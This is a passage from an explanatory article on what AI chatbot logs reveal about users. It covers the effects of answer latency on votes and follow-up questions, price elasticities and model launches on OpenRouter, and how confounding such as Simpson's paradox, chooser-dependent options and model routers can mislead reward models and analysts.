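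The site may also have created another natural experiment in October 2026, when its developers fixed the fault that cut the pauses short. A long stored answer should now take about three seconds to appear. If the site still replays stored answers, later logs could show whether the penalty has shrunk.

The lottery covers an unusual group of conversations. Visitors asked a second question in only 8.8% of them, compared with 23% of the site's conversations overall. Someone who needs a wedding toast might read both versions carefully regardless of speed, and is unlikely to word the request exactly as a stranger would. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about visitors who ask common questions, but weaker evidence about people with more individual requests.

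### When a model is busy

To study waiting itself, Chen and colleagues used 324,029 conversations from February 2025 to May 2026 in which both first answers were fresh. The median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower answer.

They first calculated how much longer each answer took than usual for that model, month and amount of text, including any reasoning written before the answer. Some requests could still be slow for reasons that length doesn't capture, so they used congestion as an instrument, measured by how slow the same model was for other visitors that day, and estimated the effect of the wait with the Wald ratio.

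A visitor can't see which company's servers are busy, and usually doesn't know which models are answering. The analysis also compares each model with the others on the same day. A class that logs on together and leaves at the end of the lesson would affect all the models that day, so most of its influence should cancel out. The comparison should also cancel much of the delay from the server fault that let one slow model hold up everyone, leaving mainly differences between providers. A remaining risk is that a teacher might tell the whole class to test a particular model, since the site lets visitors choose. But when congestion was high, visitors didn't choose their own models more often, write longer prompts, or have more experience.

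Congestion is a strong instrument, with an F-statistic above 1,000, but the assumption that it affects visitors only through waiting is less secure. Models wrote slightly less reasoning when servers were congested, so the answers themselves may also have changed slightly. Reassuringly, Chen and colleagues got the same estimate for follow-up questions when they stopped adjusting for length and reasoning. They also acknowledge that a blocked server can make the page itself sluggish, and adjusting for the text would not correct for that.

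Slow answers didn't clearly win or lose votes. Doubling the time an answer took lowered its chance of winning by an estimated 2 points, with an uncertainty range of −5.4 to +1.4. This rules out a large reward for slowness but leaves room for a moderate penalty. An alternative analysis that ignored which model was on which side of the screen found a loss of almost 5 points, larger than chance alone would easily produce. The main analysis is more convincing because it doesn't mix up the effect of slowness with the strength of the model on each side, but it doesn't show that slowness has no effect.

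Waiting had a clearer effect on what visitors did next. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. This figure comes from comparing all slower and faster conversations after adjustment, so it depends on the adjustments having removed the important differences between them. The estimate based only on congestion is almost the same, at 1.4 points, but it provides only modest support because its margin of error runs from roughly zero to 2.7. Comparing conversations by the same visitor gave similar results, which makes it less likely that slow answers simply went to less curious people.

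The chance of a second question barely changed among the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. This comparison doesn't use the instrument. Ordinary swings in congestion changed waiting times by only about 10%, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone has to wait two minutes.

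### Waiting for ChatGPT

People visit compar:IA to compare models, so they might be more patient or more easily distracted than someone using a chatbot to get something done. Chen and colleagues therefore also examined 4,378,514 replies in WildChat, where people used one OpenAI model at a time and didn't vote. The median reply took 6 seconds. The researchers measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation.

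They again measured congestion by how slow a model was for other users, this time within the same hour. OpenAI's servers also handled requests from its many other customers, so a WildChat user could face a delay unrelated to anyone on WildChat. But the balance checks showed that in congested hours, people wrote shorter messages, received shorter replies and were less likely to be in the United States. If people who write short messages also tend to have short conversations, congestion would seem to drive users away even if nobody minded waiting.

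The researchers dealt with this by comparing different models within the same hour, which cancels out any change in users that affects all models alike. The differences in message and reply length disappeared, and the difference in the share of American users more than halved. However, the comparison couldn't use 41% of the replies, because they were from hours when people used only one model. It also can't rule out changes in who was using a particular model. For example, if a newly released model attracts curious people who ask one question and leave, and their traffic also slows it down, the log will contain slow replies followed by short conversations.

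Users sent another message after 39% of replies. When a reply took 18 seconds instead of 6, that chance fell by 1.3 percentage points in the adjusted comparison and by 1.8 points in the congestion analysis (standard error 0.7). The congestion estimate rose to 6.7 points when Chen and colleagues compared replies sent to the same internet address. The chance fell in all three estimates, but the size of the drop evidently depends a lot on which users the analysis compares.

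The congestion estimate also varied by model. It was a precisely estimated loss of 1.9 points for the older GPT-3.5 models, but a gain of 1.3 for GPT-4 and later models, with a standard error of 1.4. The second estimate is consistent with either a small gain or a small loss, so the data don't show that congestion put off users of the newer models. The pattern also differed from compar:IA's, with most of the decline coming between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest tenth. There doesn't seem to be one length of wait at which people generally give up.

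### Do these results conflict?

Laboratory evidence appears to support making people wait. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 Americans three writing or advice tasks and a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. They randomly assigned each person one delay, and all answers appeared at the same speed once they began.

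People who waited 2 seconds for answers rated their thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing. Only two of the seven ratings changed with the delay, and the result for usefulness is weak enough that, with seven ratings tested, it could be due to chance.

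This is compatible with the congestion results, because Tan and colleagues delayed the first word, while congestion delayed the last word of an answer that typically took 20 seconds. Users might take a short pause at the start as a sign of thought but find a long wait for the rest tedious. The replay lottery instead removed the sight of the answer being written.

The participants sent about as many prompts after long delays as after short ones, although one person in the 20-second group reported trying to use fewer because the delay was annoying. But they were being paid to finish three tasks, so visitors to compar:IA, who can leave if a delay annoys them, may behave differently.

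A pause doesn't always help, even in the laboratory. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people speak to virtual-reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond 4 seconds. A thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" reduced some of the irritation, but a loading icon with a sound had no significant effect. The 4-second threshold probably doesn't apply to typed chats, because silence is more awkward in a spoken conversation than a blank space is on a screen.

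The results are harder to reconcile with Caoui's view that slowness explains why reasoning models do worse on LMArena than their benchmark scores would predict. That shortfall is 0.37 units of utility, enough to cut a model's share of decisive votes from 50% to about 41% against an otherwise identical rival. If LMArena voters reacted to delay as compar:IA voters did, a reasoning model would have to take about 23 times as long as its rival to lose that many votes, by the central estimate. At the end of the margin of error where delay has the largest effect, three times as long would be enough, so slowness remains a possible explanation.

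Another possible explanation is that extra reasoning raises scores on maths and coding tests more than it improves answers to everyday questions. In that case, a model that matched those scores without the extra reasoning would probably be better at other things, and voters would prefer it even if both models were equally fast. Reasoning models were still among the most popular on LMArena overall, and the penalty appears only after adjusting for their high test scores.

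### Why votes can miss the cost of waiting

The same delay had no clear effect on votes but made people less likely to continue. This makes sense because votes, like other picks, reveal only differences in utility. However much the visitor hated waiting, the time is gone whichever answer they choose, so a vote based only on the value of the answers can't reveal the loss. Asking another question is different, because it probably means waiting again. The visitor will do so only if

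*value of another answer > utility lost by waiting for it + effort of asking.*

Here the wait remains in the comparison, and a slow first answer may lead people to expect a slow second one. An analyst who relied on votes alone would conclude that speed is worth almost nothing. A company that acted on this might switch to models that write slightly better answers but take far longer. Its answers could then get better votes while its users asked fewer questions.

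Follow-up questions can miss effects of delivery that show up in votes. Replaying an answer roughly halved its chance of winning a vote but had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked another question. The congestion results suggest that long waits led people to ask fewer follow-up questions, but they don't show how much those questions mattered to visitors. Some may have given up on important questions, and others on questions they would have asked only to pass the time.

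## What do price changes and new models reveal about users?

Developers who build AI into their own software usually pay for every token, in addition to waiting for answers. OpenRouter, which sells them access to many models, publishes each model's price and the number of tokens it processes. If developers buy more when a price falls, the size of the increase is a clue to how much the extra answers are worth to them.

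Economists measure how buyers respond to price changes with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, a small price cut increases use just enough to keep total spending the same, while at −2 it raises spending. Many people in the AI industry expect cheaper AI to raise spending and call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

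### One log, three elasticities

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity from OpenRouter's public figures. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because several companies may host the same model and each sets its own price. Each of their 32,539 observations gives the number of tokens that one host processed with one model on one day. They ran the estimate three times, with stricter controls each time.

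| Price differences that remain | Elasticity | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Between all models and hosts on the same day | −0.55 | −0.73 to −0.37 |
| Within the same model, across hosts and over time | −1.08 | −1.45 to −0.71 |
| One host's price changes, relative to other hosts of the same model that day | −1.11 | −1.54 to −0.68 |

The first estimate controls for anything that affected the whole site on a given day, such as its rapid growth. But it still compares good, expensive models with poor, cheap ones, so customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The second estimate controls for everything constant about a model, including its quality and reputation, and the elasticity roughly doubles.

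Two problems remain. A model might go out of fashion just as its hosts cut their prices, or the cheapest host might also be the most reliable. The third estimate therefore removes each model's daily ups and downs and any lasting differences between its hosts. It implies that a host that cuts its price by 10% while its competitors keep theirs will process about 12% more tokens than it otherwise would. The margin of error includes −1, at which revenue would not change, so we can't tell whether the cut would raise or lower the host's revenue.

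Even if −1.11 is exactly right, it mostly reflects customers moving between sellers of the same thing. If the host gains 12 million tokens and 10 million of them come from its competitors, customers' total use has risen by only 2 million. Demirer and colleagues reason that the elasticity for the whole market must be well below one in size, which would rule out the Jevons paradox in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years, since firms need time to work out how to use cheaper AI.

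### Who is reacting to the price?

OpenRouter's customers can pick a host themselves or leave the choice to a routing program, which takes price into account. Suppose half the tokens come from customers who stick to one host whatever it charges, while the program routes the other half with a price elasticity of −2.2. The overall elasticity would be −1.1 even if no customer had noticed a price change. Customers who use the program presumably like low prices, but how far their traffic moves depends on OpenRouter's formula. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that routing may account for some of the price sensitivity they find.

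In their estimates, hosts that generate text faster process slightly fewer tokens, more likely because heavy demand slows a host down than because customers prefer slow hosts. This seems to have little effect on the price estimate, which hardly changes when speed and the other performance measures are left out. But prices may also respond to demand. A host with idle machines might cut its price to fill them. Low prices would then coincide with weak demand, and the −1.11 would understate how much customers care about price.

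The same model can also differ between hosts, which the measurement study *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines. A host can limit how much text the model accepts or store the model's numbers less precisely. The third estimate removes such differences only if they stay constant. If a host switches to a less precise version on the day it cuts its price, customers may be reacting to both changes.

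The sample also leaves out most AI usage. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, process most of OpenRouter's tokens, but weighted by use, their prices change in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with about 10.5% for open-weight models. Closed models therefore provide almost no price changes to study. OpenRouter itself accounts for only about 2% of the world's monthly AI tokens, according to *AI Premium*, a study that relates OpenRouter data to stock returns.

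The 2025 paper called its elasticities preliminary. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a new version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract lists four findings instead of six, cites only OpenRouter's data and omits the elasticity, but still includes the thousandfold fall in the price of a given level of intelligence.

### Why OpenRouter calls demand inelastic

Aubakirova and colleagues, using OpenRouter's internal records, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that demand is relatively price-inelastic. They plotted each model's use against its price and found a nearly flat line, on which a model that costs 10% less gets only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06.

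The line compares different models, so the hidden-quality problem is severe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash yet processed about 55% more tokens, presumably because it offered something developers were willing to pay for. Demirer and colleagues' first estimate has the same weakness, but it covers only open-weight models and adjusts for speed and capacity, which may be why it is already further from zero. Aubakirova and colleagues say they don't try to analyse causes. Their flat line is good evidence that price alone doesn't explain which models people use, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if Anthropic halved its prices.

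To study demand for closed models, an analyst needs price changes. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University thesis (Lisk, 2026), found that changes in individual models' prices over time made up just 0.02% of all price variation. Lisk therefore combined each company's models into flagship, balanced and value groups, which raised the share to 23%. But a group's average price also falls when customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no model's price has changed. Lisk tried to correct for this by using the number and quality of competing models as instruments, and estimated an elasticity of −0.78. That estimate assumes the total market is twice the size of OpenRouter's observed use. If it is only one and a half times that size, the elasticity is −1.10.

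Lisk's estimates of substitution are less sensitive to that guess. When a product's price rises by 10%, use of a typical product of the same kind, open or closed, rises by about 1.3%, while use of the other kind rises by less than 0.1%. Developers seem to treat open and closed models almost as separate markets. But Lisk's model allowed for only this division, so another, such as between coding models and the rest, might be just as sharp.

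### A sale on two models out of three

In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most powerful, then Terra, then Luna, the cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could use Terra and Luna at half price. Three days into the sale, OpenAI also cut its own prices, so Terra cost 60% less than at launch and Luna 90% less. Sol's price stayed the same, which makes it a natural comparison.

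According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, which were discounted, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which was not yet discounted. For changes this large, elasticity is the logarithm of the change in use divided by the logarithm of the change in price. After adjusting for Sol's growth, it is roughly −1.8 for Terra and −1.1 for Luna. When Sol was offered at half price on 17 August, its use jumped immediately, so the discounts almost certainly caused much of the earlier increase for Terra and Luna.

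The exact figures are less certain. All three models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, and a cheap model may spread differently from an expensive one even without a sale. The sale was also an advertisement, so price alone may not explain its effect. If Terra's low price drew some customers away from Sol, Sol's growth is too low a benchmark.

An analyst would also want to know why the price fell. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the company's cuts to lower running costs, which would be unrelated to demand. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to customers' growing interest in price and to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If OpenAI cut prices because customers were about to leave, use would have fallen without the cut, and comparing use before and after would understate the cut's effect.

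OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of the share Terra and Luna gained came from models made by companies other than OpenAI. Those models didn't necessarily lose customers. Their use rose slightly during the sale, and their share fell because total use grew faster. Without the sale, some of that growth might have gone to them, or it might not have happened.

### Cheaper or better?

The whole-market elasticity comes closest to showing how much more AI people want when it gets cheaper, but it is the hardest to measure because no part of the market keeps its old prices for comparison. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that token prices fell thirteenfold in a year, and that new OpenRouter data show spending on tokens levelling off and the elasticity approaching zero. These claims are hard to reconcile. With an elasticity of zero, a thirteenfold fall in price would cut spending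 to a thirteenth. Flat spending would require thirteen times as many tokens, an elasticity of −1. Both could be true only if something else kept spending up, such as new customers or a move to more expensive models.

Customers moved to better models in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant that year, while the median model score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of benchmark results. Many developers apparently used falling prices to get better answers instead of saving money. They didn't all want the best model available, since 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less when the top model scored over 0.7.

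The average price people pay also varies with the task, at $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. Demirer and colleagues read this as a difference in willingness to pay, but the price paid is only a lower limit on what something is worth to the buyer. A translator who would pay $5 but finds a 17-cent model good enough looks the same in the log as one who would pay no more than 18 cents.

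### When a new model arrives

A new model changes the options instead of the price. If its launch takes customers from one existing model but not another, the one that lost customers is presumably the closer substitute. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined three launches on OpenRouter, and Demirer and colleagues added more, including two on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The table shows six of these launches.

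| Launch | What happened to other models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained; rivals barely changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost use but kept a substantial amount |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No visible losses; total use grew with the new model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gradually stopped growing |
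| Grok Code Fast 1 | No change in rivals' trends |
| GPT-4o (on Azure) | The share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell at once |

None of the OpenRouter launches caused a sudden loss of usage for a rival company. Even when GPT-4o arrived on Azure, the models that lost usage were probably OpenAI's own, since few others were widely used there. Claude's customers look especially loyal. Fradkin notes that many kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens when Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9% to 60.4%). Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, but brand loyalty or a good fit with particular coding tools would also explain why they stayed.

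These comparisons are interrupted time series with no group of customers who missed the launch, so OpenRouter's overall growth can hide a model's losses. OpenRouter's daily tokens rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. At that pace, a typical model's use would grow by about 43% in twenty days. If the model lost 30% of its customers to a new one over the same period, its use would look flat (1.43 × 0.7 = 1.0), and an analyst would conclude that it had lost nobody.

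Fradkin also has to assume that a new model's launch doesn't bring people to OpenRouter. Someone who had been buying from OpenAI directly might join OpenRouter to try Gemini. The log would record this as a new customer and a growing market, even though OpenAI had lost a sale. The public figures are mostly totals for each model, so researchers can't trace that person's switch.

Some launches changed more than which models were available. Grok Code Fast 1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was free in the popular coding app Roo Code, so its rapid rise may be due more to the price than to the model. Demirer and colleagues also picked successful launches, which leaves out new models that customers tried and rejected. The customer is often an app developer, who can change an app's default model and so switch thousands of people who never knew they had a choice.

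### Staying with a familiar model

Many customers don't switch at all. In Azure's records, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one model. It is tempting to conclude that each firm has found the model it likes best. But a firm will stay whenever

*extra value of the new model < cost of switching to it.*

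Suppose a company pays $200 a month for a model, and another that it considers equally good costs $120. Switching would take $1,000 of an engineer's time to rewrite and test the company's prompts. If the company expects to use the new model for only a year, it would save $960 in fees, so it keeps the old one. An analyst who ignores the switching cost would wrongly conclude that the old model's answers are worth at least $80 a month more to the company.

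*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* suggests that companies keep using old versions of open-weight models alongside newer ones because the old versions are a safe choice, even when a better one exists. The old versions have already passed the companies' tests, and the companies have tuned their prompts for them. The paper notes that its snapshot of demand can't prove this, and that researchers would need to follow groups of customers from one version to the next.

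Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the customers who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, were still active on it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among those who started later. They think these early customers had a problem that no previous model could solve, and then built their systems around the one that did. On that account, the customers first chose the model because they preferred it, but they may have stayed to avoid rebuilding their systems. Early customers may also be keener than later ones.

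We learn more from customers who leave and come back. Aubakirova and colleagues saw this pattern with two DeepSeek models, where the share of active customers rose again after an initial fall. A returning customer has usually seen an alternative and gone to the trouble of switching twice, so the return is hard to explain by inertia. But a price change or a fault in the rival model could also bring people back.

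The end of the GPT-5.6 sale was a test of whether people respond only to the current price. Terra and Luna doubled in price when the half-price offer expired, and an elasticity of −1 would have halved their use. Instead, OpenRouter found that daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. Only 32% of the customers who had tried the models during the sale were still using them, but those who stayed were much larger users. They may have built the models into their software during the sale and found it easier to pay full price than to switch. Or they may have only just finished testing the models and started using them in earnest, in which case the sale helped them discover something they wanted at full price. Six days of records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

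People also adapt their wording to the model they use. A study of 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 found that they started varying the wording of their requests again after the switch. Their earlier, settled wording may therefore have been a habit that suited GPT-3.5 rather than a fixed preference.

Comparing new customers with existing ones can help separate habit from preference, because new customers have no old prompts to rewrite. If 70% of existing customers use the older of two models but only 30% of new customers choose it, the difference may reflect how much the effort of switching keeps existing customers on the older model. This comparison works only if both groups want the same things, which is doubtful on a service where one group came to write software and the next might have come for role-play.

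## How does confounding make logs misleading?

When groups of users want different things, an analyst who pools their records can get the answer backwards. Suppose a chatbot's log shows how often users accepted long and short answers in two kinds of task. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Long answers accepted | Short answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 640 of 800 (80%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
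| Casual chat | 60 of 200 (30%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Both together | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Users accept short answers more often than long ones, by 10 percentage points in coding and by 10 points in casual chat. Overall, though, the acceptance rate is 20 points higher for long answers, only because most of them went to coders, who accept most answers of any length. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A company that looked only at the overall rates might tell its model to write more.

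The task is the confounder. It affects length, because the model writes more when someone asks for code, and it affects acceptance, because people use working code but often move on from a chat. Length also affects acceptance directly, and the company wants to know that effect. To isolate it, an analyst can compare long and short answers within each task and then average over the tasks. Half the requests are for code, so users would accept 55% of answers if all of them were long and 65% if all were short.

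Splitting the data isn't always right, though. Suppose long answers are more complete, and users like complete answers. If the analyst compared only equally complete answers, they would miss one way length helps. The log can look the same whether a third variable influences length or results from it, so the analyst has to know how the service works.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Developers often train reward models on votes from people who wrote the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that these people may differ in both what they ask and what they like. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their votes could learn that jargon improves medical answers in general, even for patients, who may find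 it unhelpful.

They set out three conditions that must hold before votes can show how people would judge answers they haven't seen. First, the recorded vote must be the one that person would give on seeing that prompt and those answers. Second, nothing unrecorded may influence both the texts people see and how they vote. The medical experts violate this condition. Third, every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing. This is called overlap.

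Whole texts can't satisfy overlap, since nearly every conversation is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that votes depend on a limited set of features, such as correctness and tone, so that only the combinations of features need to appear in the log. Some combinations may still be scarce. For instance, a log may contain few answers that are both complete and succinct, because complete answers are usually long.

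They tested how much this matters with a simulated user who cared three times as much about following instructions as about truthfulness. The reward models saw only the texts and the user's picks. In the hardest test pairs, one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the two qualities were unrelated in the training data, the model correctly predicted 64.5% of the user's picks on these pairs. When their correlation was 0.9, it predicted only 57.8%, where guessing would get 50%. The correlation in the original collection of texts is 0.63.

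Their main experiment adds confounding. It uses a well-known dataset in which some prompts ask for help and come with judgements of helpfulness, while others try to provoke harmful answers and come with judgements of harmlessness. Other researchers had added artificial labels, so that every pair of answers had a verdict on both. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, from half the time (no link) to always (as in the original data). These are the results for the model they designed to resist confounding:

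| Training prompts that match the rater's aim | Accuracy on matching prompts | Accuracy on mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

If a developer tested the model only on more data from the same source, its measured accuracy would rise as the confounding increased, even though the model was getting worse at predicting what someone who wants help would think of an answer to a provocative prompt.

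The design did help when there was some overlap. It penalises the model for relying on features that reveal the rater's aim. When 80% of prompts matched, it scored 61.3% on mismatched prompts, compared with 56.7% for a simple model. With no mismatched prompts in training, it did no better than the simple model, because the data contained none of the comparisons it needed. All the models were also given each rater's aim, which an ordinary log doesn't record.

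### Options that suit the chooser

The choice set can also cause confounding. Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who pick a dog 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the options changes nobody's choice, but three quarters of the dog people see the fish, compared with a quarter of the cat people. The fish therefore appears to make dogs more appealing, since 50% of people offered only a cat and a dog choose the dog, compared with 70% of those also offered a fish.

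Economists say there is a context effect when the available options change how much people like one of them. Some context effects are real, as when people choose a medium-priced wine because the list includes a more expensive one. But Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if the options depend on the chooser, people who each follow the logit formula can together produce any pattern of choices. So we can't tell from choices and choice sets alone whether a context effect is real.

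Tomlinson and colleagues found a likely example of confounding in a survey of how San Franciscans travel to work. Of the people who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among those who could also cycle, 83% did. Being able to cycle surely doesn't make people want to drive. The researchers who prepared the data had worked out each person's options from their other answers. For example, they listed walking only for trips of less than four miles. When Tomlinson and colleagues added personal characteristics to their models, the evidence for context effects mostly disappeared.

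The same thing could happen if a chatbot company showed its most powerful model only to subscribers. Subscribers might choose the mid-range model more often than other users do, and an analyst might wrongly attribute the difference to the longer menu.

Tomlinson and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to give more weight to records in which someone saw an unlikely set of options, so that the weighted log looks as if the options had been drawn at random. The analyst needs to know the characteristics that determined what each person saw. The other is to include people's characteristics in the utility formula, which works if those characteristics account for their tastes. Weighting is often more realistic for a recommender system, because the company knows what information its program used. It is less realistic when people find options by browsing.

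Tomlinson and colleagues applied the weights to hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, using details such as the number of adults and children in the party. Travellers seemed to care a great deal about price without the weights, but much less with them. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the site was already showing travellers hotels they would like, so travellers picked the cheapest. This is plausible, but the researchers had no data on choices among randomly selected hotels to check it against, and they could only approximate the probability of each set of options.

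They checked the method in simulations. As the link between tastes and options grew stronger, unweighted models got better at predicting choices from the same source but worse at predicting choices from random options. The reward models showed a similar pattern. Weighting made the simpler models more accurate on random options.

If the log contains no personal details, the options may indicate people's tastes. On data from an online shop, Tomlinson and colleagues grouped customers by the items they had viewed and fitted a separate model to each group. These models described the purchases better than a mixed logit, which identifies types of customer from the purchases alone.

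### A service that responds to its users

AI services also create confounding by deciding which model answers each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, a program that chooses the model using factors such as the conversation's type and complexity. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals including when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

Users may not know which model they got. OpenAI says that when someone selects the fast Instant version of GPT-5.5, ChatGPT may pass a complex request to the slower Thinking version and may not always show this. Many users found the original router opaque, according to The Decoder, and in 2026 OpenAI made automatic switching optional. But automatic selection continues in ChatGPT's Dots, which choose a model for each task and can use several for one job, according to *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*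 (Sood, 2026).

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that a larger model can look worse than it is if a router sends it the harder requests. The same reversal occurs with long and short answers, though there the confounder is the task rather than difficulty. With prices, the bias runs in the opposite direction, because hidden quality can make it look as if customers don't mind paying for an expensive model.

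The damage can be large. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) used 44,241 prompts with a known quality score for each of 13 models' answers. It simulated a log by keeping one model's result per prompt, with better answers more likely to be kept. When cost didn't matter, a router trained on this log without correction scored 66.9 for answer quality. Routers trained with various corrections scored between 83 and 85, close to the 86.0 of one trained on every model's results. A real router can only predict which model will answer well, so the bias in a real log could be quite different.

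Some routers also respond to a user's reactions. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes a program that checks each new message for signs of dissatisfaction and can then move the conversation to a stronger model. If the user is unhappy because the task is hard, the next answer will probably disappoint them too, and the stronger model will look bad. If the first answer was unlucky, the next one would probably have been better anyway, and the stronger model will get too much credit. An analyst who doesn't know that dissatisfaction can trigger the switch can't correct for either bias.

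### Weights and their limits

If the log records the confounder, an analyst can reweight it instead of splitting it. Inverse-probability weighting counts each record

*1 ÷ (probability of the condition the user actually got)*

times. In the example, coders got a long answer with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2, so each long coding answer counts 1.25 times and each short one 5 times. In casual chat it is the other way round. The weighted acceptance rates are 55% for long answers and 65% for short ones, the same as from averaging over the tasks.

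The method fails without overlap. If coders always got long answers, no weighting could show what they think of short ones. The method is also unreliable when there is little overlap. If only 10 of the 1,000 coders got a short answer, each would count 100 times, so one of them changing their mind would move the estimate for short answers by 5 points.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) applies such weights to recommendations, where people can't click on something they never saw, and gives the same warning about small probabilities. Weighting for what people saw doesn't correct for whether they choose to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people copy an answer only if they like it and also choose to act, so someone who doesn't react to an answer may still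 have liked it.

Tsiourvas and colleagues predict how well a model would do on each request. Where the log shows how that model actually did, they add the prediction error to the prediction, weighted by one over the probability that the request went to that model. With enough data, the resulting estimate is correct if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, so it is called doubly robust. They also cap extreme weights, which makes the estimates steadier but can bring back some bias.

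All these methods assume that the analyst has recorded every confounder. Real requests don't come labelled "coding" or "casual chat", so the analyst has to infer the type of request from its text. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning, in which one program predicts the condition from the request and another predicts the outcome. The analyst then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. For routing, they consider it an open question whether the prompt and other logged context are enough to account for confounding. The text may not show how urgent a request is, for example, since a student with an hour until the deadline may type the same words as one with a week.

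### Confounders that nobody recorded

An instrumental variable that meets the usual conditions can correct for hidden confounders, but Tomlinson and colleagues say such variables are hard to find for choice data.

Another approach is to compare each user with themselves. This removes the effect of anything constant about a person, such as medical training, but it needs people who appear repeatedly under different conditions. It doesn't remove the effect of anything that changes from one request to the next. If every user in the example brought the same mix of coding and chat, long answers would still come out ahead in each user's own records, by 70% to 50%. Similarly, a router that responds to dissatisfaction gives the same person a stronger model when things are going badly.

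People's moods also change, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that votes shift with a rater's passing state. The standard method instead treats votes as noisy readings of a fixed preference. The available data typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the vote, so an analyst can't tell whether a rater was tired or alert.

When a hidden confounder remains possible, the analyst can at least ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose some requests in both tasks are hard in a way the log doesn't show, and that hard requests tend to get long answers. In the simplest case,

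*bias = (drop in acceptance for hard requests) × (how much more common they are among long answers).*

Hard requests would account for the entire 10-point advantage of short answers if they lowered acceptance by 40 points and were 25 points more common among long answers, since 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The recorded confounder, task, helps us judge whether a hidden one could plausibly explain the remaining difference. Acceptance differs by 50 points between the two tasks, and coding is 60 points more common among long answers, which gives a bias of 30 points. This is the gap between the pooled result, where acceptance is 20 points higher for long answers, and the result within tasks, where it is 10 points lower. A hidden confounder that caused a third as much bias could explain the 10-point difference even if length had no effect. Such a confounder would be less plausible if the analyst had also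 adjusted for language, time of day and past use, and each had barely changed the result.

The analyst can also report a range. If hidden confounders could shift the result by at most 5 points either way, short answers are better by 5 to 15 points. With no assumptions about confounding, the range is much wider. Switching everyone from short to long answers could lower acceptance by up to 40 points or raise it by up to 60, because we don't know how the users who got short answers would have reacted to long ones, or vice versa.

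### What a service could record

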